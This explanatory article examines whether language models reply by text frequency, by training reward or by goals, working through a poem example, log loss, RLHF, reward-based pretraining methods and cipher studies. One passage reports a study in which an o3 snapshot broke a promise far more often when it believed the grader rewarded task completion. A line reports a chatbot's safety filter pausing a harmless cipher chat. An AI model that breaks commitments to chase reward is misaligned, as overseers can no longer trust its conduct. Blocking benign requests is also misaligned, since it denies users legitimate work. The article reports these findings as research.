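# Reward and frequency in language-model prediction

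## What do frequency, reward and goal mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers fit these weights first to a very large body of existing text and then, usually, to examples and scores of their own choosing. Researchers disagree about whether to describe the resulting model as giving back whatever usually follows in text, giving whatever its training rewarded, or pursuing a goal that its words serve. The same reply can fit all three descriptions, and "frequency" and "reward" can each refer to more than one claim.

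Suppose a user types "Is my poem good?", and in the training text only three replies ever follow this question: "It is lovely" (60% of the time), "It needs work" (30%) and "The second line does not scan" (10%). These percentages are text frequencies. They measure how often people write each reply, which may have little to do with how good the poems are. Even if nine poems in ten had a line that does not scan, most people might still write "It is lovely" to be polite.

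### From probabilities to a reply

A language model reads and produces tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows a German title of 12 words that becomes 27 tokens. For the poem, we can safely treat each word as one token. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution.

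The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A model that matched the example would give "It" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "The" 0.1. After "It", the token "is" would get 2/3 and "needs" 1/3, and after "It is", "lovely" would be certain. So "It is lovely" would have a probability of 0.9 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.6, as in the example.

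To produce text, the software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Random sampling draws each token with its own probability, so of a thousand users, about 600 read that their poem is lovely and about 100 read about the second line. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so all thousand read that their poem is lovely. The model is the same in both cases, and the change in decoding setting raises the share from 60% to 100%. Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely reply. Suppose the two replies that begin with "It" had frequencies of 35% and 25%, and the remark about the second line had 40%. "It" would still be the most likely opening, and greedy decoding would continue to "It is lovely", even though the remark about the second line was the most common reply.

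Temperature is an adjustable compromise between greedy decoding and plain sampling. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Plain sampling produces an odd token fairly often, because each one is improbable but there are so many of them. The network gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by the temperature τ before this step has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they add up to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the most probable of four tokens has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. For the poem, a temperature of 0.5 at every token changes 60/30/10 to roughly 79/20/1, and a temperature of 2 changes it to 44/31/25. A model that gives the most common answer more often than the training text does may therefore just be running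 at a low temperature.

### Two meanings of "only by frequency"

Someone who says that a model predicts "only by frequency" may be thinking of counts. To estimate the probability of a word w after some text h, count how often h occurs in the training text, count how often w comes next, and divide:

P(w | h) = count(h followed by w) / count(h)

Models of this kind are called n-gram models, where n is the length of the sequences they count. Most possible contexts have never occurred, so these models have no counts for them. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. With 30,000 tokens, there are about 2.4 × 10²² possible five-token contexts, so a text of five trillion tokens could contain fewer than one in four billion of them. Most of the missing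 contexts are gibberish, but sensible ones are missing too. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts of entire sentences. For "Is my villanelle about the bus depot good?" the formula most likely gives zero divided by zero.

When a context never occurs in the corpus, the usual fix is to drop words from its front until the rest does occur. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with an index that finds the longest matching context, of any length, in trillions of tokens. In a test on human-written text, with counts from 360 billion tokens, the longest match gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for sequences of five tokens. When at least fifteen tokens of context matched, the figure passed 75%. These rates are high for a method that only counts. For the villanelle, though, the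 longest match might be only the word "good" and a question mark, and the text after it would be opinions on unrelated things, such as restaurants and used cars.

The phrase can also refer to a learned conditional distribution, which is a function fitted to the text that gives next-token probabilities for any context, including contexts that never occurred. Count-based models needed explicit rules for unseen contexts, as *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (2021) recounts, but neural networks can handle them without such rules. Kyunghyun Cho's lecture notes, *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), show how with a small training text. Similar words follow "three" and "four" in the text, so the network places the two at nearby points in an internal space. It then gives "three groups" a reasonable probability even though the pair never appeared in training.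 In the same way, predictions for a question about a villanelle can draw on training examples of questions about poems. Relevant context can also come from much earlier in the text. In an example from Kong and colleagues, friends meet in a bar and order something a sentence later. Based on the last few words alone, they could be ordering a three-course menu, but the mention of the bar makes a beer more likely.

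In practice, word counts and similarity in meaning explain much of what a language model predicts, especially early in training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, took more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, the largest with 12 billion weights. They tried to predict the log-probability each snapshot gave to a word using only the word's overall frequency, its probability based on counts of five-word sequences, and its similarity in meaning to the context. These three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variance early in training. The share later fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above half. That share somewhat overstates the role of counts, because similarity in meaning is not a count, although counts of longer sequences might have explained more.

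"Only by frequency" is false of large language models if it means that they predict by counting, though counts remain a good rough guide to their predictions. If it means that they learn a probability distribution, it fairly describes what the first stage of training fits. But that second meaning rules out very little, since a network may have to keep track of metre, or of how fragile the poet sounds, to match the text well.

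### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The network takes in running text, mostly from the web, and predicts each token from those before it. The log loss, which the next section explains, scores the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights to raise that probability. The result is a base model. Asked about the poem, it would give answers in roughly the proportions 60/30/10, if it answered at all. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced a second request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a sensible continuation of the text, since requests often come in lists.

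In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a response they chose. The score is the same as before, but it covers only the response tokens. Training adjusts the weights to make similar responses more likely. If every chosen reply about a poem names a fault, the model will start to name faults. The model is still learning from frequency, but in text that developers picked instead of text that people happened to write. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities that the base model already has, more than adding new ones.

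Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on its own output. People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then give any reply a numerical score, its reward. The language model then writes replies to prompts, the reward model scores each reply as a whole, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this method is attractive because qualities like tone or harmlessness are hard to define through a single correct response. Raters can prefer a false answer. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin print, the preferred answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie included the false claim that Americans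 use the word for all processed food in bottles. The rejected answer was just "Yes". Similarly, if raters enjoy praise, "It is lovely" will become more likely.

People who work on reinforcement learning call the model a policy, meaning something that chooses actions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the situation is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the action adds that token to the text. The policy is the same network with the same next-token distribution, and calling it a policy is not by itself evidence that the model wants anything.

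Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this loop but bases the reward on a check. The check can be a rule that compares the output with a reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes, or a set of tests that a program has to pass. Rules can also check form, such as length or the presence of a keyword. No rule can determine whether a poem is lovely, but one could count the syllables in the second line and reward the complaint about scansion when the count is off.

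Developers don't always follow the order of this list. They typically alternate between training techniques and tests until they are satisfied with the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For reasoning and agent work, they often skip preference training and go straight from fine-tuning to verifiable rewards, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports.

### Three meanings of "shaped by reward"

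Suppose a trained model answers "It is lovely" 95% of the time, and someone says that reward shaped the answer. They may mean that reward during training caused the model to prefer that reply. We can test this by repeating the training with a different reward and keeping everything else the same. Clay and colleagues did so with a single competition mathematics problem. Their starting model solved it in 3.9% of 128 attempts. The model solved it in 10.2% of attempts after training that rewarded only a correct final answer, and in 92.2% after training that also gave credit for correct intermediate steps. The change in reward caused the difference between the last two figures. Improvement after reinforcement learning would not have been enough to show that the choice of reward mattered, because they also confirmed an earlier finding that random rewards can raise the mathematics scores of one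 model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when the training prompts are few and all mathematical.

The remark may also mean that the model's replies lean towards what scores well. This is a claim about how the model behaves now, and it makes sense only relative to a grader, meaning whatever assigns the score. We can check it by having the grader score a large sample of the model's replies and comparing the average with that of the replies in the training text. With a grader that gives 1 for praise and 0 for anything else, the text averages 0.60 and the finished model 0.95, which is a clear lean. But a lean can arise without reward. A base model never trained with reward averages 0.79 if someone sets the temperature to 0.5, and fine-tuning on flattering examples would also produce a lean. Reward can also cause a habit that another grader scores poorly. An editor who gives points only for remarks about scansion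 would score the finished model close to zero, even though reward caused its habit of praising.

The most ambitious reading is that the model represents reward, or some other outcome, and chooses its reply to bring it about. High scores cannot establish this, because reward may have strengthened "It is lovely" into a habit without anything inside the model representing raters or rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Their test changes those beliefs while keeping the task the same. In the poem example, one copy of the model would learn from invented documents that graders reward praise, and another copy would learn that they reward candour. If both still said "It is lovely", their beliefs about graders would not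 be driving the reply.

The real experiment tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, on a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. These gaps are evidence that the model's beliefs about reward influence its choice. They don't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave that distinction out of their definition.

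Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly, so it could be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense without meeting the definition of reward-seeking.

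Behaviour is goal-directed if it changes with the circumstances so as to bring about the same outcome. That outcome need not be reward. For example, a model might choose its words so that the user keeps writing poems. To test for this, one could describe one user who gives up when criticised and another who loses interest when praised, and see whether the model praises the first and criticises the second. Even if it did so reliably, it would be unclear whether the behaviour came from a goal of the model's own, because people in ordinary text adjust what they say to get what they want, and a model that only predicts them well will do the same.

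## What does next-token training reward?

Pretraining scores a model on text that someone has already written. The score at each position is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.105 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, 2.303 nats if it gave 0.1, and infinite if it gave zero. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so its loss is the sum of its token losses. We can therefore work through the poem example with whole replies.

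### Why the log loss leads to frequencies

If the model gives "It is lovely", "It needs work" and "The second line does not scan" the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average loss at the text frequencies of 60/30/10 is

L = −0.6 log q₁ − 0.3 log q₂ − 0.1 log q₃

A model that matches the frequencies has an average loss of 0.898 nats. A model that favours the common reply more heavily, with probabilities of 80/15/5, has an average loss of 1.003 nats. A model that is certain of "It is lovely" has zero loss 60% of the time and infinite loss otherwise, so its average loss is infinite.

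Matching is best because, at any other set of probabilities, moving a little probability from one reply to another can lower the loss. Moving a small amount ε raises the loss by about ε times the first reply's ratio of frequency to probability, and lowers it by about ε times the second's. At 80/15/5, the ratios are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the praise and 0.1/0.05 = 2 for the remark about scansion, so moving probability from the praise to the scansion remark lowers the loss. Such moves stop helping only when all the ratios are equal, and since the frequencies and the probabilities each add up to one, every probability must then equal its frequency. The remaining loss of 0.898 nats comes from the variety of the text, and a model can get below that only by using more of the context, such as the poem itself.

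Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution, as *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) explains. Many scores meet this condition, but according to a 1979 result cited in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), the log score is the only proper score, apart from changes of scale and added constants, that depends only on the probability the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred. This is convenient when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the text shows only one of them at each position.

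Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, though, so each has a single continuation that follows it 100% of the time. A model that has memorised the text therefore has the lowest log loss on it. A network moves towards 60/30/10 because the same weights have to handle thousands of similar questions about poems, and it can't store a separate answer for each.

### A reward for naming the right token

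Now suppose the model must name a reply and scores 1 if it is the actual one and 0 otherwise. A model that always names "It is lovely" averages 0.60, while one that draws its answer from the matching distribution averages 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

| Model's probabilities | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average right-or-wrong reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.898 | 0.46 |
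| 80/15/5 | 1.003 | 0.53 |
| 100/0/0 | infinite | 0.60 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, although both compare them with the same text. A model trained with the log loss learns how often each reply occurs, while one trained with the right-or-wrong reward learns the most common reply.

The two objectives also differ in their individual training steps. A formula in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) implies that the log loss pushes the observed token's score up by one minus its probability and pushes each other token's score down by its own probability. Averaged over the text, the push on each reply is its frequency minus its probability, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the 60/30/10 frequencies. At those same probabilities, the right-or-wrong reward's average push on a reply is the reply's probability times its frequency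 minus the average reward of 0.46. That comes to +0.084 for "It is lovely", −0.048 for "It needs work" and −0.036 for the remark about scansion, so the most common reply keeps gaining probability until the model gives only that reply.

The log loss can be written as a reward. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the prediction of one token as a complete game in which the model draws a token from its own distribution. The paper shows that the log loss has the same gradient as a reward of 1/probability for drawing the token that came next and 0 for drawing any other. If the model gives the scansion remark a probability of 0.05, it will draw it one time in twenty, but the reward for a correct draw is 20. The larger reward exactly offsets the rarity of the draw, so how strongly the remark is reinforced depends only on its frequency in the text. A flat reward of 1 lacks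 this correction, so it favours whatever the model already tends to produce.

Wu and colleagues also made moderate changes to this reward during pretraining, in models with 1 billion to 20 billion weights. A larger reward for the true token made the models' distributions more peaked and a smaller one made them flatter, but the usual measure of predictive loss ended up about equally low in every case. The more peaked models also did better after later reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though variety is commonly expected to help a model explore.

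### Reinforcement Pre-Training and its relatives

Several methods introduced since 2025 add an explicit reward to next-token prediction. The model writes out some reasoning before it predicts, and the reward reinforces reasoning that led to a good prediction. The methods differ mainly in how they score the prediction.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training, which gives a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and 0 if it doesn't. They started with a 14-billion-weight model that could already reason at length and trained it on competition mathematics, skipping tokens that a small model predicted easily. On the hardest held-out tokens, the trained model was right 23.75% of the time. The starting model was right 20.43% of the time when it picked its most probable token and 1.41% of the time when it reasoned first. Accuracy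 here is the same right-or-wrong score as the reward, so the gain shows that the model got better at finding the mode, but it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities moved closer to the frequencies.

A second comparison trains the same model on the same text with two different objectives. The model initially scored 51.2% on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It scored 56.3% after Reinforcement Pre-Training and 10.7% after ordinary next-token training. A likely explanation for the drop is that the published solutions are short and polished, and a model that learns to match them stops producing the long trial-and-error reasoning it relied on.

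The model often reasons about frequency. In one sample, it has to continue a passage on vectors after the words "we can go over some". It lists common continuations, such as "examples", "steps" and "methods", then considers which of them textbooks tend to use. The reward favours the most common continuation, and here the model looks for it by reasoning about how people write.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* rewards a whole predicted sentence if another model judges that it means the same as the text that really follows. This changes what counts as the most common continuation. Suppose the 60% of continuations that were praise were split among six wordings of 10% each, while "It needs work" kept its 30%. An exact-match reward would favour "It needs work", while a reward for meaning would favour praise in any wording. The method raised the score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model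 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 31.3% to 39.4%. The baseline was the same model before this stage, so the gain also includes the effect of extra text and computation. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) moves further from exact wording by rewarding similarity between the network's internal representations of the predicted and real continuations.

*RLP* (2025) keeps the logarithm by rewarding reasoning for how much it raises the log-probability of the true token, compared with predicting without reasoning. If reasoning moved the model from 80/15/5 to 60/30/10, the average reward would be 1.003 − 0.898 = 0.105 nats. Reasoning that made the model certain of "It is lovely" would have an average reward of minus infinity. So in principle, this method still trains the model to match frequencies.

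*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes rewards that tie the reasoning to a single answer. In its example, Mary works in a hospital and deals with patients and medical staff, and the text continues "Mary is a". The next word is "nurse", which the model already rates as more likely than "doctor". Rewarding a correct guess can teach the model to produce reasoning that Mary must be a nurse, although nothing in the passage rules out a doctor. In the paper's method, the model instead describes the plausible next words. A second, frozen language model reads only this description, and the reward is the probability it gives to the true word. A description that narrows the choice to nurse or doctor therefore earns partial credit.

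Partial credit gives a smoother signal, but it doesn't change what is optimal. If a description leads the frozen model to give the three replies probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the average reward is 0.6q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.1q₃. This is the same average as with right-or-wrong reward, and it is highest when the frozen model is certain of "It is lovely". The full version of BOW subtracts 0.1 times the total difference between these probabilities and the ones the frozen model gives after reading the context itself. If those are 60%, 30% and 10%, certainty still earns 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, while matching them earns 0.46. Matching would earn the most only if the penalty were more than 0.25 times the difference. Shen and colleagues also flatten the frozen model's probabilities with a temperature of 5, which makes certainty hard to reach.

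Their results show broader reasoning. Annotators compared descriptions for 150 contexts, with ties allowed. They chose the full version of BOW as the most comprehensive 83% of the time, compared with 48% for the original model and 25% for one trained with a right-or-wrong reward, which fits the arithmetic above.

A test on questions with ambiguous references fits it less well. The original Qwen model got 36% right, the right-or-wrong version 56%, the full version of BOW 79%, and the version trained with a simplified form of *RLP*'s log-based reward only 15%. With a Llama model, the log-based and right-or-wrong versions both stayed within two points of the original. The optimum of a score is where next-token probabilities should end up after enough training, but it is a poor guide to how a short run of training on reasoning will affect answers to a different kind of question.

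### The log loss as reward learning

All of these methods add a reward to prediction. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues, more ambitiously, that every model trained on ordinary next-token prediction already contains a reward model, equivalent to one that inverse reinforcement learning would find. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) takes the rival view that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are behaviour cloning, in which the model copies recorded actions without inferring anything about their purpose.

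Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a version of the claim for supervised fine-tuning. Call the text so far s, the next token a and the network's score for it Q(s, a). In logarithms, the softmax function is then:

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all tokens a

The same equation describes an agent that maximises total reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied (entropy). Q(s, a) is the agent's value for choosing token a, and V(s) is the best total it can expect from s onwards. The reward for a single token is the value of choosing it minus the value of the text it leads to: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text s with token a added.

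Inverse Q-learning, a method from robotics and control, looks for scores under which the demonstrated behaviour comes as close as possible to the best achievable total. For a text with tokens a₀, a₁ and so on, it maximises the average of

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

The sum is the reward that the demonstrated text collects, and V(s₀) is the best total available from the start. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) inside the sum splits it into two parts. The first, Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)], is the log-probability of the text. The second, Σ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)], reduces to V(s₀), because the intermediate values cancel and a finished text has value zero. This cancels the −V(s₀) at the end, leaving only the log-probability of the demonstrated text. Maximising that is the same as minimising the log loss.

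The proof requires that future rewards count as much as immediate ones and that the method put no extra constraint on the rewards. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already found the same connection starting from inverse reinforcement learning, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their objective is the log loss plus λ times the square of the implied reward, so it reduces to the plain log loss when λ = 0.

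Rearranging the definitions gives the reward of each token in a trained model:

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

So a token's log-probability is its reward plus the change in value it causes. In the poem example, if we treat each reply as a single choice, we can take the rewards to be the logarithms of the frequencies, which are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. An agent that maximises this reward plus the entropy bonus will answer in the proportions 60/30/10, but without the bonus it will always say "It is lovely".

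### What the recovered reward adds

The algebra is correct, but it would work for almost any text, including text by people who had no purpose. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if a policy gives every action some probability, it is optimal for a family of rewards. You can assign any value to each situation, and some reward will produce both those values and the observed policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result and adds a rule for picking one reward from the family.

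One reward that fits the poem example gives each token its log-probability, so the opening words "It" and "The", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, get −0.105 and −2.303. Another reward subtracts 5 from "It" and adds 5 to whichever word follows it. Every complete reply still has the same total, so both rewards lead to the 60/30/10 split. If the agent has to stop after one word, however, it outputs "It" 90% of the time under the first reward and about 6% under the second. We can't choose between these predictions using the probabilities in the text.

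That matters because, as Cao and colleagues point out, people usually infer a reward to predict behaviour when circumstances change. They show that the reward can be determined, up to a constant, by observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates. Ordinary text provides neither, since each new token is added to the end.

We also can't get the right values from the network, because adding the same number to all the scores at one position changes V and the implied rewards but leaves the probabilities and the log loss unchanged. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether rewards taken from trained models correlated with output quality. For models trained with the plain log loss, the rank correlations with measures of summary, translation and mathematics quality were between −0.05 and 0.04. The correlations rose to between 0.17 and 0.65 when training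 included their extra term and some of the model's own outputs.

The proof behind *Generalist Reward Models* assumes that the training data consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This may be roughly true of carefully chosen fine-tuning examples, but it is hard to believe of web text, where much of the praise may be just politeness.

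Li, Vu and colleagues tested whether the recovered reward is useful. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 example answers, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on rewards taken from the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the fine-tuned models' answers on three sets of prompts. When the reward was just the fine-tuned model's log-probability, the further-trained models lost more often than they won in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with win rates from 40.3% to 50.6%. This is partly because log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total and the reward favours short answers.

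The successful version subtracts the model's log-probability halfway through fine-tuning from its log-probability at the end. It won between 55.2% and 66.8% of the time. This reward favours tokens that became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning, even if they are still unlikely. Suppose the halfway model gives the three poem replies probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the finished model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. "It is lovely" then gets a reward of log(60/70) = −0.15, and the remark about scansion gets log(10/5) = 0.69, although it is still the least likely reply. The reward reflects the direction in which fine-tuning was moving, which can't be worked out from the finished model's probabilities without the halfway model.

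Another variant used log-probability plus the value terms from the network's own scores, and it won between 51.8% and 63.5% of the time. *Beyond Imitation* derives that the value terms should cancel over a whole reply and leave the average training signal unchanged, so this variant should have done no better than log-probability alone. The gain must have come from something the proof doesn't cover, perhaps the way the experiment handled the end of a reply.

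Interpreting next-token training as inverse reinforcement learning has therefore produced a useful training method, but it explains little about what the model learns beyond the text frequencies. A model that matches those frequencies behaves like an agent whose reward is the logarithm of text frequency, or any of countless other rewards that add up to the same totals.

### Why pretraining gives no credit for steering

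Steering the text means choosing words for their effect on what comes later. Pretraining never rewards a model for this, because the model's predictions don't become part of the text. If the writer's next words were "It needs work", the model predicts what follows those words, even if it had given a 99% probability to "It is lovely". This is called teacher forcing.

Suppose that conversations are easy to predict after praise, with an average loss of 0.1 nats on the rest of the exchange, and hard to predict after criticism, with an average loss of 3 nats. In the training text, 60% of replies praise and 40% criticise, so the average loss on the rest of the exchange is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.26 nats. That figure stays the same whatever the model predicts for the reply, so giving extra probability to praise only raises the loss on the reply, from 0.898 to 1.003 nats at 80/15/5. If the model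 were instead scored on conversations it had written itself, it would benefit from steering them, because always praising would cut the later loss to 0.1 nats.

Writing the log loss as a reward doesn't change this. In Wu and colleagues' version, the model samples a token from its own distribution, but the token is discarded after scoring and the next context again comes from the data. Inverse Q-learning involves future values, but they cancel in the proof, and each token's contribution depends only on its own probability. Reinforcement Pre-Training changes this only within the model's reasoning, where early words earn credit for the prediction they lead to. The document being predicted stays fixed. In RLHF and RLVR, by contrast, the model writes the reply, and the reward reinforces the reply's first word along with its last.

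Pretraining can still teach a model to prepare for later text. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the computation at each position can use results from earlier positions, so training on a later token also adjusts how those earlier results are computed. A network can therefore learn to work out a poem's metre in the first line to help predict the fourth. Training rewards it for predicting the fourth line well, but not for changing the text to make that line easier to predict.

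The drawback of teacher forcing appears when the model generates text, because its own tokens then become the context and may include mistakes that no writer in the training data made. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) describes this as a basic weakness of behaviour cloning, in which the model learns in situations that the demonstrators reached but then has to act in situations that it reached by itself. The log loss specifies what the model should predict only in the demonstrators' situations, so its behaviour in other situations depends on how the network generalises.

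## How closely do outputs follow the frequency of text?

If training on text pushes a model's probabilities towards text frequencies, those frequencies should influence its answers even in tasks where they are no help. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They expected a next-word predictor to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if a simple rule determines the answer.

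### A cipher with one right answer

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so a decoder doesn't need to know which sentences people tend to write.

The prediction comes from Bayes' rule:

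P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. The second factor matters when the decoder is imperfect, because the first is then above zero for some wrong answers. Suppose the right answer fits the message 20 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times more common as text. The wrong answer is then five times as likely as the right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it performed this calculation, not that models actually perform it.

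*Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-4 on 100 sentences from a news site and two less likely versions of each. One version replaced some words with improbable words of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and the other also shuffled the words. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. When reversing a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. Its mistakes could be fluent, as when it decoded a cipher that shifted each letter by 12 places and turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

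GPT-4 was also more accurate on tasks that are more common in web text. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, which are the most common shifts in web text. For every other shift, its accuracy was below 3%, although the procedure is the same. It sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse order, which people mention about 150 times less often in web text. It sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and people mention these two orders about equally often.

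Unlikely answers and rare tasks affect a model's outputs separately. An unlikely answer has to compete with likelier ones, and only this is an effect of text frequency. A rare task gives the model few examples to learn from, so its effect is more like that of too little practice.

### From o1 to the models of 2026

GPT-4 answered these questions without working through them first. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens when the answer was unlikely in all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability.

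The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed with o1. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words, but only 3% when it had to use the second letters. o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores this high can hide a difference in difficulty, and o1 used far more tokens on the second-letter version. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the answers were unlikely, it also did better on a cipher that shifted letters by 13 than on one that shifted them by 12.

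Both studies are now dated, and later tests repeat only parts of them. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, published in April 2026, Sweigart gave several current chatbots a short rot-13 message and reported that even the fast versions could read it, although Claude Opus 4.6's safety filters paused the chat. One ordinary message in the most common cipher can't show whether rarity still matters. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which generates written strategies to put in a model's prompt, compared different shifts on somewhat older models, including o3-mini. The strategies helped more on uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around from Z to A. If so, the earlier difficulty was partly in working out the procedure, and a few sentences of instruction could partly make up for a lack of training examples.

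*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared classic probability puzzles with modified versions and found that models still did better on the familiar ones. Models running without step-by-step reasoning, including GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4, had the weakest results. Several models gave the classic answer "switch" to a puzzle whose changed details made it wrong. We would expect this if a common continuation were overriding the problem as stated, but rewording a puzzle can also make it harder, and some stronger models identified the original puzzle anyway.

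Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems with a harder kind of question in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each of their 2,925 items describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. In one example, the description fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, but says that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may choose Einstein despite the "not" because "special relativity" is so strongly associated with him.

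With light reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 11.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.5%. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its error rate may be misleadingly low. More reasoning cut Claude's errors to 6.2% but barely helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. Lack of knowledge explains only some of the errors, because in 61% of the cases that Claude got wrong with light reasoning, it correctly answered separate questions about the two relevant facts.

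Hu and colleagues found that models chose the wrong candidate less often when that candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favored names that appear more frequently. They measured fame by the views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Claude with light reasoning was wrong 17.4% of the time when the wrong candidate was the more famous one and 34.2% of the time otherwise, and all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting showed a difference in this direction. They suggest that the choice depends on how strongly a name is associated with a particular award, employer or field, but they couldn't check this because the models' developers have not published the training text.

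### Comparing predictions with counts

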